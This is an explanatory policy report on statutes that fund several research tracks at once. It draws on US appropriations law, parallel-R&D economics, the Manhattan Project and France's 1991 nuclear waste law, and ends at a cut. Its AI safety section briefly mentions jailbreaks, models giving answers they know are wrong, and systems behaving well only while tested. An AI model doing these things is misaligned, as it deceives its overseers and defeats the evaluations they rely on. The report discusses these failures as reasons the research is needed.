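# Laws That Fund Several Unproven AI Safety Research Programmes at Once

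## What a multi-track research mandate is

A multi-track research mandate is a legal provision that requires a government to pursue two or more research approaches to the same problem at the same time. Each approach, or track, has its own method, budget and team, and the tracks together make up a portfolio. Success depends on the portfolio's combined result, so a programme can succeed even if two of its three tracks fail. France passed such a law for nuclear waste in 1991, and the United States passed one for chemical weapons in 1996. Most of the evidence on how these mandates turn out comes from fields like these rather than from AI.

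A legislature can instead respond to a hard problem by choosing one technology and building it, which costs the least if the choice is right. US law on destroying chemical weapons roughly followed this approach before 1996. Under a 1988 amendment to the U.S. Code's *Destruction of existing stockpile of lethal chemical agents and munitions* (2001), the Army had to prove "the technology to be used" at Johnston Atoll, in the Pacific, before it could test equipment at almost any other destruction plant. The singular "technology" referred to incineration.

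A legislature can also fund an agency and let it choose which research to support. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports basic research outside medicine, mostly works this way. Congress gives it money in a few large accounts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), a guide by Congress's research staff. Appropriators add more detailed wishes in the reports that accompany their bills. For 2026, the Senate committee backed work on AI interpretability without specifying an amount. An agency with this much freedom may well fund five approaches to one problem, but it can also legally drop four of them the next year.

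With a prize, by contrast, the legislature describes the result it wants and pays whoever achieves it, by any method. Britain's Longitude Act of 1714 offered up to £20,000 for a way of finding longitude at sea. In a pure prize, the competitors rather than the state pay for failed attempts, which keeps out anyone who cannot afford to lose. The legislature also has to know in advance exactly what would count as success.

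A multi-track mandate suits a legislature that does not know which method will work and does not want the agency to rely on one. Yearly budgets can also keep several methods going for a while. For fiscal year 2026 the Trump administration proposed cancelling NASA's projects on nuclear thermal and nuclear electric propulsion, two ways of driving a spacecraft with a reactor. Congress kept both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). But a one-year budget does not oblige the next Congress to do the same.

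### Authorization and appropriation

In the United States, a mandate can become law without providing any money, because Congress normally authorizes programmes and funds them in separate steps. According to *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023), an authorization defines what the government may do but provides no money. It can create a programme and cap its later funding. An appropriation provides the money by letting an agency make commitments and payments for stated purposes, usually within a stated period. This separation comes from House and Senate rules, not the Constitution.

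Congress may appropriate less than it authorized, or nothing at all, even where the authorization says "not less than". The agency's legal duties remain in force without the money, so the law can require it to do work that it cannot pay for.

The gap between what Congress authorizes and what it appropriates can be wide, as it has been for the National Science Foundation (NSF). The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized steep yearly increases for the agency through 2027. The table compares the authorized amounts with the regular appropriations, in billions of dollars.

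| Fiscal year | Authorized | Appropriated | Share of authorized amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.9 | 8.8 | 74% |
| 2024 | 15.6 | 9.1 | 58% |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 9.1 | 54% |
| 2026 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 49% |

Even with a one-off supplement of $1.0 billion in 2023, the shortfall over the four years is about $25 billion. The Act authorizes $18.9 billion for 2027. The President requested $4.0 billion, and the House bill contains $7.0 billion (COSSA, *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis*, 2026). The draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* contains $8.8 billion. The deadline for a decision is December 11, 2026 (McKenzie, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, 2026).

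An earlier law, passed in 2002, also authorized more money than Congress later provided. It authorized $9.8 billion for NSF in 2007, but Congress appropriated only $5.9 billion. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Joel Widder (2026), a longtime advocate for the agency, complains of authorization bills that "loaded the agency with obligations and never sent the money."

Some laws that authorize a programme also supply its money, without a separate appropriation. Well over half of federal spending goes to programmes funded this way, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process*, though these are mostly entitlements and not research. As a small example, the CHIPS and Science Act gave NSF $50 million directly for training in microelectronics, alongside the $17.8 billion it authorized for 2026.

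Congress can also write the research order into the appropriation, as it did for chemical weapons in 1996. The amounts, purposes and time limits in an appropriations act bind the executive, which generally may spend neither more nor less than the stated sum, according to *The Appropriations Process*, an overview by Saturno and Megan Lynch. How firmly they bind is now disputed. *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, reports that in September 2026 President Trump proposed cancelling $810 million only days before the authority to spend it expired, which left Congress too little time to act. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that the law does not allow this. The administration disagrees, and in 2025 the Supreme Court let a similar $4.9 billion cancellation go ahead without ruling on its legality. An appropriation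 therefore protects a research track much better than an authorization does, but the track can still lose money that Congress has voted for it.

### The levers a statute has

Besides setting the total budget, a legislature can shape a multi-track mandate in seven main ways. It can name the tracks, require a minimum number of them, reserve shares of the budget, fix a date for the decision, appoint an independent evaluator, freeze the option that the government would otherwise use, and set rules for how tracks close or join.

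The most direct way for a law to require several research tracks is to name them. The French Parliament's *Loi no 91-1381 du 30 décembre 1991* (1991) names three lines of work on highly radioactive, long-lived waste, to be pursued simultaneously: separating out the long-lived elements and transmuting them into others, disposing of the waste deep underground, and conditioning it for long storage at the surface. In 1996, the US Congress instead asked for "not less than two alternatives" to incineration and left the programme's manager to find them. Named tracks are hard for an agency to evade, but they reflect the science as it stood on the day of the vote. Setting only a number leaves room for later science, but it also permits two near-copies of the same idea unless the law says how different the tracks must be.

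Neither law reserved a share of the budget for each track. The French text contains no sum of money, and the American one set money aside for the search as a whole. Congress does use percentage floors elsewhere, though it tends to divide money by place rather than by method. For 2026, the Senate committee directed that at least 20% of the funding for one NSF innovation programme go to institutions in states that win little federal research money, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). A similar floor for methods would stop an agency from nominally keeping a track it dislikes while giving it two researchers and no equipment. The floor would have to be written into the act itself because, as Saturno points out, legislative history is not legislation.

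A decision date forces someone to compare the tracks. The French government had at most fifteen years to send Parliament an overall assessment, together with a bill that would authorize a disposal site if the results warranted one. The same law created a national commission to write the reports, with half its twelve members chosen by the two houses of Parliament. The commission is an independent evaluator, meaning a body outside the funded programmes that reports to the legislature on their progress. Without one, legislators have to rely on people whose jobs depend on the answer. A 1998 US law went less far. It required a nongovernmental organization to examine only the cost and schedule of the chemical weapons alternatives, and the findings went to the Defense Department.

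The default option is whatever the government will do if the research turns up nothing new. For chemical weapons it was incineration, and the Army could have finished its incinerators while the alternatives were still in the laboratory. Congress therefore barred spending on the construction of incinerators at two depots, Lexington Blue Grass and Pueblo, until 180 days after the Secretary of Defense had reported on how well each alternative worked. It also required a programme manager who had never been in direct control of the incineration programme. Of all the measures available, delaying the default probably has the most serious drawback, because the original problem remains unsolved in the meantime.

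Down-selection is the decision to stop some tracks and continue others. It needs an endpoint, an agreed test of whether a track has succeeded. Congress wrote one in 1998, and it remains in the U.S. Code. To reach the pilot-plant stage, an alternative had to be as safe and cost-effective as incineration and comply with environmental and safety law. It also had to be capable of destroying all the munitions by the date incineration would have, or by the treaty deadline if that was later. The French law has no comparable test, and no rule for closing a track early or adding a fourth. Its closest provision requires the yearly report to cover research abroad, so that Parliament would at least hear of new ideas.

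### Technical AI safety research

A mandate for AI would have to name approaches to making AI systems safe, or at least count them. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which drew on comments from more than 100 conference participants, divides technical AI safety research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release by monitoring them and intervening. It defines this research as work that makes AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful, and it excludes policy research. It also states that current science does not fully cover all the risks.

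Developers already use several of the approaches below. An approach may work on today's systems and still be unproven, because the concern is about more capable ones. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that general capabilities will not jump suddenly as developers put in more computing power and research effort, so that tests on one generation of systems remain informative about the next. They leave the novel risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level, to future work.

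Training from feedback is the most familiar approach. People, or an AI model following written principles, rate a system's answers, and training makes the system more likely to give answers that score well. The rater's judgement limits the method. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the gap between system and overseer widens. Their example is a system whose confident answers survive human scrutiny even though it knows they are wrong.

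Scalable oversight is an attempt to close that gap by giving the human judge help from AI, such as a second model that looks for flaws in the first one's work. It may or may not keep pace with more capable systems. The helper can share the blind spots of the system it checks, and on questions no human can answer, there is no independent result to compare its verdict with.

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to find out what it represents and why it acts as it does. Shah and colleagues treat this mainly as a way to strengthen other safeguards. Researchers who understand only part of a model can find a harmful aim there but cannot rule one out in the rest. Tools that work on today's models may also miss whatever a more capable model does differently.

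Formal guarantees are mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. They would be the strongest evidence available, but Shah and colleagues think it is unclear whether approaches with theoretical guarantees will be ready in time. A proof also covers only what is in the specification, and defining "causes no serious harm" precisely enough for a system that acts in the open world may be as hard as the proof itself.

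Robustness research aims to keep a system's behaviour steady under unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round its safety training. Testers measure robustness by attacking the system to see how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability. Shah and colleagues say that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Resistance to today's attacks is also weak evidence of how well a system with more dangerous abilities would resist more determined attackers.

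Evaluation measures what a system can do and how it tends to behave. It doesn't make a system safe by itself, but the other approaches all need it to show that they work, and a statute would need it for its endpoints. Song and colleagues report that benchmarks miss much of the complexity of real use, and that tests of a system's values can give very different results after simple design changes. More capable systems could also recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts.

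The boundaries between these approaches are not clearly defined. Song and colleagues found that researchers use inconsistent definitions and classifications, and they do not claim that their own are better. A legislature that named tracks would have to define each one in the text of the law. Otherwise, an agency could satisfy an order for three tracks with three versions of training from feedback.

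## When funding several approaches at once pays

In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, began to ask when parallel research is worthwhile. Air Force planners tried to specify a whole weapon before development began. RAND's economists thought first estimates were too unreliable for that, according to *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011). Two of them, Klein and Meckling, argued in *Application of Operations Research to Development Decisions* (1958) that a developer should begin with an approach that leaves many end products possible, and narrow the choice as the work proceeds. They imagined two managers: Mr. Optimizer, who looks for the best design at the outset, and Mr. Skeptic, who commits money in stages and reviews what he knows before each one. They thought Mr. Skeptic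 would do better.

Their colleague Nelson (1959) turned this advice into a model in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*. He found the case for parallel work clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which of several designs was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the finished system. Cheap prototypes matter because the government pays for every track at the start but for only one at the end. Research on an unsolved problem usually meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on how far a track must go before anyone can judge it.

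### How many tracks to fund

Suppose that each track has the same chance p of success, and that no track's result depends on another's. One track fails with probability 1 − p, so all n tracks fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one success solves the problem, an extra track helps only when all the others fail. If each track independently has probability p of success, and success is worth V, the nth track adds V × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) to the expected value. The government should keep adding tracks as long as the next one adds more than it costs.

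If a success is worth 100, and each track costs 5 and has a 20% chance of succeeding, the first track adds an expected value of 20. The second adds 16, because there is a 20% chance that the first has already succeeded. The seventh adds 5.2, just more than it costs, but the eighth adds only 4.2, so seven tracks are worth funding. Together they cost 35 and have a 79% chance of at least one success, for an expected net gain of 44.

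This number changes surprisingly little when the inputs change. If success is worth 1,000, the rule gives seventeen tracks, far fewer than seventy. Any value of p between 10% and 20% gives seven, and even 30% gives six. This helps a legislature, which has no good way to estimate p for an untried method.

In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, the economist Scherer (2011) concludes that the less likely each approach is to succeed, the more of them a funder should support. This holds only down to a point. In the example, a track with less than a 5% chance of success does not cover its own cost, so the funder should support none. Similarly, for trials that cost $1,000 and succeed 1% of the time, Scherer found no schedule that was profitable when a success would bring in $7,500 a year or less.

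### Tracks that fail together

The formula changes if the tracks share a weakness. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a shared flaw that would make all of them fail, and that each otherwise succeeds with probability 0.4. A single track still has a 20% chance of success, so looking at the tracks one by one would not reveal the difference. But the chance that at least one of n tracks succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^n), which stays below 50% however many tracks the government funds.

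| Track added | Expected gain, independent tracks | Expected gain, shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2nd | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| 3rd | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| 4th | 10.2 | 4.3 |
| 5th | 8.2 | 2.6 |
| 6th | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| 7th | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| 8th | 4.2 | 0.6 |

At a cost of 5 each, only three tracks are now worth funding. Together they have a 39% chance of at least one success and an expected net gain of 24. A government that wrongly assumed the tracks were independent would fund seven and expect a net gain of 44, but its true expected gain would be less than 14.

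The correlation between any two tracks in this example is only 0.25, where 1 means that they always succeed or fail together. This fairly mild dependence more than halves the right number of tracks, while large errors in estimating p hardly change it. A funder with limited time for analysis should probably use it to study what the tracks have in common, which applies to AI safety approaches as much as to weapons.

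Dependence between approaches can also help a portfolio. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that basic research sometimes has one right approach and nobody knows which it is. Suppose that exactly one of five approaches is right. Each has a 20% chance, as before, but now every failure improves the odds of the rest. Each approach funded adds a full 20 percentage points to the chance of success, and funding all five guarantees success at a cost of 25. This is the best case for a parallel programme, though it requires confidence that the right approach is among the five.

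Dasgupta and Maskin mainly ask whether competing researchers will spread out across different projects by themselves. In their model, two teams each choose a project from a range. Similar projects tend to succeed or fail together, and unusual ones cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the team that produces it takes the whole reward. If one team moves to a less similar project, the other team becomes more likely to succeed when the first fails. Society gains from that, but the team that moved gets nothing for it, so it has too little reason to move. The two teams therefore choose projects that are more alike than is best for society.

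Dasgupta and Maskin derive this result from assumed rewards, not data on real laboratories, and they hold the number of teams fixed. Still, the reward they assume fairly describes patents and scientific priority, where the second person to make a discovery gets little. If they are right, an open call for proposals will tend to attract nearly identical projects even when every applicant acts sensibly, and a legislature has an economic reason to specify how different the tracks must be.

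### Parallel or one after another

A government can also try its tracks one at a time and stop at the first success. With the seven independent tracks above, it would try just under four on average, spending about 20 instead of 35 with the same 79% chance of success. But if each track takes three years, the search would last nearly twelve years on average, and twenty-one if the first six tracks fail, compared with three years for running all seven at once.

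In a 1961 article, Nelson illustrated the choice with a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor design needs another $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds several prototypes at once, it finishes only one, choosing a good design if there is one. Scherer noticed that Nelson had left out a cheaper option, which is to build one prototype, drop it if it is poor and start another. The table gives the expected results, and its last row covers building up to three prototypes one after another.

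| Plan | Cost ($ million) | Time (months) | Cost plus $1 million per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three in turn | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Two prototypes are faster and cheaper than one. The second costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%, which saves an average of $12 million in later development. Of the plans in the table, building three at once is best if a month of delay costs $1 million, and building them one at a time is best if it costs less than about $500,000. Scherer argues that the cost of delay should be the benefit people would have had from a finished result in the meantime. For a public programme, the best plan depends on this number, which is often the least certain of all.

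When tracks run one after another, their order also matters. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) treats each technology as a closed box with an unknown prize, a cost of opening and a delay. Each box has a reservation price, the sure reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box. The searcher should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop once the best prize found exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

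In Weitzman's example, a technology called alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Another, omega, costs 20, takes two periods and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Interest is 10% per period. Alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7, so a government that could fund just one should choose alpha. If it can fund the second after seeing the result of the first, it should start with omega, whose reservation price is about 58 against alpha's 56. If omega succeeds, there is no need to fund alpha, which is still available if omega fails. The advantage of starting with omega is tiny (56.3 against 55.9), but it means a long shot can be worth funding first even when it would be a poor choice as the only project.

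If every box contains either the same prize or nothing, the rule simplifies to opening the box with the highest chance of success per dollar first. Weitzman warned that his rule does not easily extend to parallel work, correlated prizes or a binding deadline. He also thought that a box whose prize is correlated with the others might be worth opening early, because it reveals something about them. A shared assumption therefore makes a track less valuable in a parallel portfolio, but possibly more valuable as the first step in a sequence.

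*Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 2001) models a designer who tests candidates in batches, starting with those most likely to work. Each test costs money and each round takes time, so batches should be smaller when tests are more expensive and larger when delay is more expensive. The paper cites the drug industry, where companies used to make and test perhaps five to ten compounds at a time. They moved to batches of hundreds or thousands when new methods cut the cost of a test by orders of magnitude.

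Running trials in batches often works better than running them all at once or one at a time. Scherer calculated the most profitable plan for trials that each had a 1% chance of success, cost $1,000 and took a year, with a prize of $25,000 a year. If all the trials ran in one batch, the best plan had 108 of them and a 66% chance of success. Splitting them into two batches raised the most profitable number to 174 and the chance of success to 83%, because more trials were worth planning when an early success would cancel the second batch. Average development time rose from 1 year to 1.4. Further splitting added little profit. He had found in earlier work that the first batch should be smaller than the later ones. These results suggest that a statute should hold back part of the money for a second round, which a single call for proposals would not allow.

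Closing a failing track early, before most of its money is spent, has a similar effect. In the earlier example, each track costs 5. If a first study costs 1 and identifies three-quarters of the tracks that will fail, 60 in 100 close early and the average cost falls to 2.6. It is then worth starting ten independent tracks instead of seven. The saving depends on actually closing the tracks that the study identifies, and on the study not rejecting good tracks as well.

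Both calculations so far leave out what the teams learn from one another. Scherer found that this learning can favour either schedule. It strengthens the case for working in turn if a finished trial improves the next one, and the case for parallel work if teams can help each other as they go.

### The Manhattan Project

The standard example of parallel research is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Nelson cited it in 1959. The bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which had to come from reactors that did not yet exist. In May 1942 the government was supporting five ways of producing these materials and expected each to cost about $100 million. James Conant, one of the scientists in charge, wrote that all five looked equally promising and that discarding some at that stage might mean "betting on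 the slower horse unconsciously".

Nobody could have planned a single route to the bomb with confidence. In October 1942, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked the physicists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need, and they said to within a factor of ten. The ranking of the routes also kept changing. According to Scherer, experts in December 1941 put the gas centrifuge among the two best methods, and officials cancelled its production plant less than a year later. Poorer countries have since come to prefer the centrifuge, so down-selection can drop a good approach that isn't ready in time.

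By the spring of 1944, the Manhattan Project was in trouble with both uranium and plutonium. The two main methods for enriching uranium, electromagnetic separation and gaseous diffusion, were not enriching it enough. The plutonium from the reactors was much less stable than earlier samples. This ruled out the simple gun design for plutonium, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of material into another.

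The plutonium work recovered as a model of rival bets predicts. A small group at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, had been working on a backup design called implosion, in which explosives crush a plutonium core from all sides. Within two weeks Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had moved most of its resources to implosion. He closed the gun programme cautiously because the new measurements might be wrong, and wrote to Groves that for a month it should remain possible to restart the work without losing more than a month.

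The uranium work went differently, and Lenfle thinks earlier writers missed the importance of this. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested adding thermal diffusion, which the project had discarded at the start but Philip Abelson had kept working on for the Navy. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but the other plants could use its product as their starting material. Groves ordered a full plant to be built in 90 days. By April 1945 the engineers had decided to run all three methods in sequence: thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation.

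Together, the three routes produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, although each fell short on its own and the formula above would count them as three failures. Lenfle concludes that managers of parallel work can combine routes, move people between them or add new ones, as well as pick a winner. Combining the routes was unusually easy here because each plant took in uranium and put out more enriched uranium. Two approaches with nothing comparable to hand over may be impossible to join. Combining the routes also required leaders who understood all of them and had the authority to reorganize them. A statute that bars moving money or staff between tracks protects the weaker ones, but it would have hindered this solution.

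The wartime setting seems to limit Lenfle's findings, although he argues that it does not. The project had almost unlimited money, and it became the textbook case because it succeeded, so it cannot show how often parallel work succeeds. Scherer, who supports the strategy, says there is no systematic evidence even on how widely organizations use it. The thermal diffusion episode also depended partly on luck, or at least on a second funder. The method was available in 1944 because the Navy had kept paying for it after the project's leaders turned it down.

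### The case for one approach

Money spent on a second track might do more good in the first. Dasgupta and Maskin allow for this exception, saying that society should pursue only one project if increasing returns to scale are strong enough. In the example, two independent tracks that cost 5 each have a 36% chance of at least one success. A single track with a budget of 10 is better if the extra money raises its chance of success from 20% to more than 36%, or to more than 32% if the two tracks might share the flaw described earlier.

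Research that needs a large machine can easily pass this test. *Decision Analysis of Program Choices in Magnetic Fusion Energy Development* examines such a choice in the American fusion programme. The government could build a major experimental facility for one of two leading reactor designs, pursue both in an accelerated programme, or delay, but it could not build half a facility. Every field has a minimum budget below which a track cannot work, and a portfolio that gives each track less than that has no working tracks. A shortage of specialists can also be the limit. If a field has only enough experts for one strong team, a law that requires three tracks may break up that team.

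High enough costs rule out parallel work even without increasing returns. If two independent tracks each have probability p of success, and success is worth V, the second track adds an expected V × p × (1 − p), which is at most a quarter of V. So if a track costs more than that, the government should run at most one at a time. A clear favourite does not by itself rule out a second track. In the worked example, an independent second track with a 20% chance of success is still worth funding until the favourite's chance reaches 75%.

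The case for concentration is also stronger when the problem can wait, because one team can try an approach, learn from its failure and apply the lessons to the next. Nelson went further and advised that, if time is not of major importance, developers should do more background research before starting development. His advice applies equally to a parallel programme and a single project.

A funder can also start with several tracks and narrow to fewer later, since a track usually costs more as it advances. A second laboratory study may be worth funding even when a second full-scale plant would not be. DuPont worked this way in the search that led to nylon. In 1934 its chemists made 81 compounds of the same family and took five into further experiments.

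## France's 1991 law on nuclear waste research

France's 1991 law is the closest precedent for requiring several lines of research at once into a problem that nobody knew how to solve. The research ran for its full fifteen years and ended in a parliamentary vote. The underground repository that Parliament then chose to pursue has still not received its permit, thirty-five years after the law passed.

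French reactors produce about three-quarters of the country's electricity. Most of their waste is weakly radioactive, and much of it already goes to permanent surface sites. Long-lived waste of high or intermediate activity is harder to dispose of. It makes up about 3% of the volume and 99% of the radioactivity, according to Amblard and Salmon's *L'évaluation de la demande d'autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo* (2026), a report for Parliament's scientific assessment office. The most radioactive part comes from La Hague in Normandy, where a plant recovers uranium and plutonium from used fuel and seals what remains in glass. Some of it stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years.

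### The deadlock before the law

In the late 1980s the government began exploring four areas for a deep burial site: Ain, Aisne, Maine-et-Loire and Deux-Sèvres. Residents protested strongly. In *Managing radioactive waste*, Le Déaut, a former president of the assessment office, recalls that they felt nobody had listened to them. On 9 February 1990 the Prime Minister, Michel Rocard, ordered the national waste agency, Andra, to stop work at the sites. His office explained in a statement, which Vie publique reproduces, that the halt was meant to allow a return to calm and dialogue.

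Rocard then passed the problem to Parliament, which had never had much say in nuclear matters. France had built one of the world's leading nuclear industries without a law to govern it and without properly consulting its legislators, as the Socialist deputy Christian Bataille wrote in a 1996 report for the Assemblée nationale, the lower house. Bataille led the inquiry for the assessment office, a joint body of deputies and senators. He later joked that a French government must be desperate if it asks the legislature to solve a problem, according to Parotte's *OPECST et le nucléaire* (2019), a study of the office's work on nuclear waste that draws on about thirty interviews.

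Neither Bataille nor the office had worked on nuclear waste before, which people on both sides took as a sign of neutrality. His inquiry lasted seven months, according to *Management of high activity nuclear wastes*, a summary by EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology offices. He held public hearings with local politicians, scientists, industry and opponents, and catalogued every technical option, including the unworkable ones. Until then the official programme had considered only deep disposal.

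Bataille recommended building several underground laboratories without assuming that a repository would follow. He also wanted research on transmutation and long-term storage, an independent committee to assess all the work, and a waste agency separate from the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), the state's nuclear research body. Parliament put nearly all of this into the law and passed it almost unanimously.

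The additional tracks therefore began partly as a way out of a political crisis. They also suited France's existing industry, as the chemist Robert Guillaumont points out in *La loi de 1991* (2005), his review of the research. France already reprocessed fuel on an industrial scale, so separating out a few more elements was a natural extension, and every reprocessing plant has to condition and store its waste.

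### What the law required

Article 4 names the three tracks: transmutation, deep disposal and long-term surface storage. For transmutation, chemists extract the long-lived elements, and a reactor then bombards them with neutrons to turn them into elements that decay sooner. Disposal could be reversible or irreversible. Waste is conditioned before storage, which means putting it into a stable form and a suitable container. In French usage, storage (*entreposage*) is temporary and disposal (*stockage*) is final.

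The national evaluation commission, rather than the organizations doing the research, wrote the official assessment of their work in public yearly reports to Parliament. Parliament chose half of the commission's members, who had to include at least two international experts. The government chose the other half from names put forward by the Academy of Sciences and the nuclear safety council.

The law's permit rules had nearly the same effect as a ban on a repository before the fifteen-year deadline, though the law contained no explicit ban. A permit to put dangerous products deep underground could be granted only for a limited time, and the operator had to remove them when it expired. Permits without a time limit would need a later law, so permanent burial required another vote.

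The law also tried to get local people to see research as separate from burial. Researchers could use radioactive sources for experiments in the underground laboratories, but nobody could store or dispose of waste there. The developer had to consult residents and elected officials before starting even preliminary work. Each laboratory would have a local committee, with local elected officials holding at least half the seats. The committee could order second opinions from approved laboratories and refer questions to the evaluation commission.

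### How geological disposal works

Geological disposal means burying waste several hundred metres down, in rock that will contain it for as long as it is dangerous. Operators first turn the waste into a solid, such as glass in a stainless steel container. They place the containers in tunnels and eventually close the site. The main threat is groundwater, which can slowly corrode the containers, dissolve the waste and carry it back to the surface. A good site delays this long enough that most of the radioactivity has decayed before anything escapes. Researchers aim to show that the dose to people would stay around the level of natural radioactivity.

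Clay suits this purpose because water hardly moves through it and many radioactive elements stick to it. At Bure, on the border of Meuse and Haute-Marne in eastern France, the clay layer is about 125 metres thick and lies roughly 500 metres down. Solid granite also lets little water through, but it can crack. Sweden has no suitable clay, so it plans to put its waste in copper containers before burying it in granite.

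The main advantage of a closed repository over surface storage is that it should remain safe without anyone looking after it. A storage building needs guards, repairs and eventually replacement, for far longer than any state has lasted. The main disadvantage is that nobody can test a repository over the period that matters, so scientists rely on experiments, models and a few natural examples. One is Oklo in Gabon, where a uranium deposit once sustained a nuclear chain reaction and the uranium and plutonium hardly moved.

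Geology can't remove every risk. People may forget the site and drill into it, and the local committee at Bure paid for an independent study of such an accident happening 500 years after closure. Experts can also misjudge the rock. France put toxic, non-nuclear waste into StocaMine, a former potash mine in Alsace, because experts thought its salt was watertight. The site opened in 1999 and had repeated incidents during its four years of operation. Amblard and Salmon treat it as an example of what to avoid.

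### Fifteen years of research

The government put the CEA in charge of the first and third tracks and Andra in charge of the second, though the law did not require one body to manage two tracks. The CEA already did research on nuclear fuel and could redirect it quickly. Andra first had to become an independent agency, which took several years. The universities and the national research centre, CNRS, were also slow to start, because the subject was far from their usual interests. Their first large joint research group dates from 1995, so many of the scientists had closer to ten years than fifteen for their research.

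The research cost €2.2 billion between 1992 and 2003, or about €180 million a year, according to a summary of Bataille and Birraux's 2005 report for the assessment office. *The 1991 and 2006 Acts*, a history of the two laws on the educational site La Radioactivité, puts spending in 2000 at €210 million, split roughly equally among the three tracks. The money came from the nuclear industry, through the price of electricity, and from the CEA's budget.

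The split was equal in 2000, but the storage track appears to have caught up only after political pressure. In his 1996 report Bataille called for more research on long-term storage, and the CEA hired 60 people for it in 1999, as Parotte notes. Because the law set no minimum share for any track, this pressure had to come from a parliamentary report.

By 2005 chemists had largely succeeded with separation. According to the Assemblée nationale's *déchets radioactifs*, a 2003 government answer to a deputy, they had shown in 2001 that extracting the minor actinides (neptunium, americium and curium), technetium and caesium was scientifically feasible. Experiments, mainly in a reactor called Phénix, had also shown that neutrons could break minor actinides into lighter elements. Bataille and Birraux reported that this cut the period of radioactivity a thousandfold, to about a thousand years.

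Industrial transmutation was much further away. It needed new kinds of reactor, which Bataille and Birraux did not expect before 2040 at best. Guillaumont thought it realistic only for neptunium and americium, and perhaps technetium. Curium remained a problem, and researchers had just given up on using France's existing type of reactor. The method also could not treat waste already sealed in glass. The law protected transmutation as a subject of research, but it did not prevent the political decision in 1997 to close Superphénix, the country's largest fast-neutron reactor, which the research needed. Researchers had to move their planned experiments to the older and smaller Phénix.

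The disposal track produced favourable results but was behind schedule. A fatal accident had stopped work at Bure for a year. In 2005 the underground laboratory was still under construction, and much of the evidence came from boreholes and foreign laboratories at Mol in Belgium and Mont Terri in Switzerland. Bataille and Birraux judged that the clay confined radioactivity well, but acknowledged that some studies were unfinished. The evaluation commission had said in 2003 that the timetable was very tight, but that the basic scientific evidence should be ready by 2006.

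The third track had the most immediate practical results. Bataille and Birraux reported that the volume of high- and intermediate-level waste had fallen tenfold since 1992 because operators now turned liquid waste into glass and compacted metal parts. Engineers had also designed storage facilities to last 100 to 300 years, compared with about 50 for existing ones.

None of the three tracks had failed, and the assessment office did not recommend closing any of them. Bataille and Birraux concluded that the methods complemented one another. Storage would hold used fuel while it cooled, which takes 60 to 80 years for some types. Disposal would take the waste that nobody could treat, and transmutation would reduce future waste. This conclusion made political agreement easier, but it also meant Parliament never had to choose between approaches it had set up as alternatives.

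### Why there was only one laboratory

The 1991 law refers to underground laboratories in the plural but does not specify how many or in what types of rock. The government appointed Bataille as mediator to find communities that would accept a laboratory. Andra surveyed three sites from the surface between 1994 and 1996. The government then chose Bure and stopped looking for sites in other types of rock.

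Local opposition prevented a second laboratory from being built in any of the areas considered, according to *The failure of the “rational” waste management policy*, a critique by Global Chance, a French group of independent energy experts. Andra published a study of granite in 2002 but had no laboratory in French granite to test its conclusions. Amblard and Salmon call the missing granite work a broken promise of the 1990s.

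The choice is defensible. France could learn from Swedish research on granite, and Saïda Laârouchi Engström, who now chairs the evaluation commission, has argued that copper containers are so expensive that a country with good clay should use the clay. But by 2006 Parliament had only one site to consider, so it could not compare Bure with another place that researchers had studied equally well. The US Congress had narrowed its search to one site by law in 1987. In France, residents' resistance had a similar effect. The 1991 law required consultation but set no minimum number of laboratories, so each refusal left fewer sites to compare.

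### The Act of 2006

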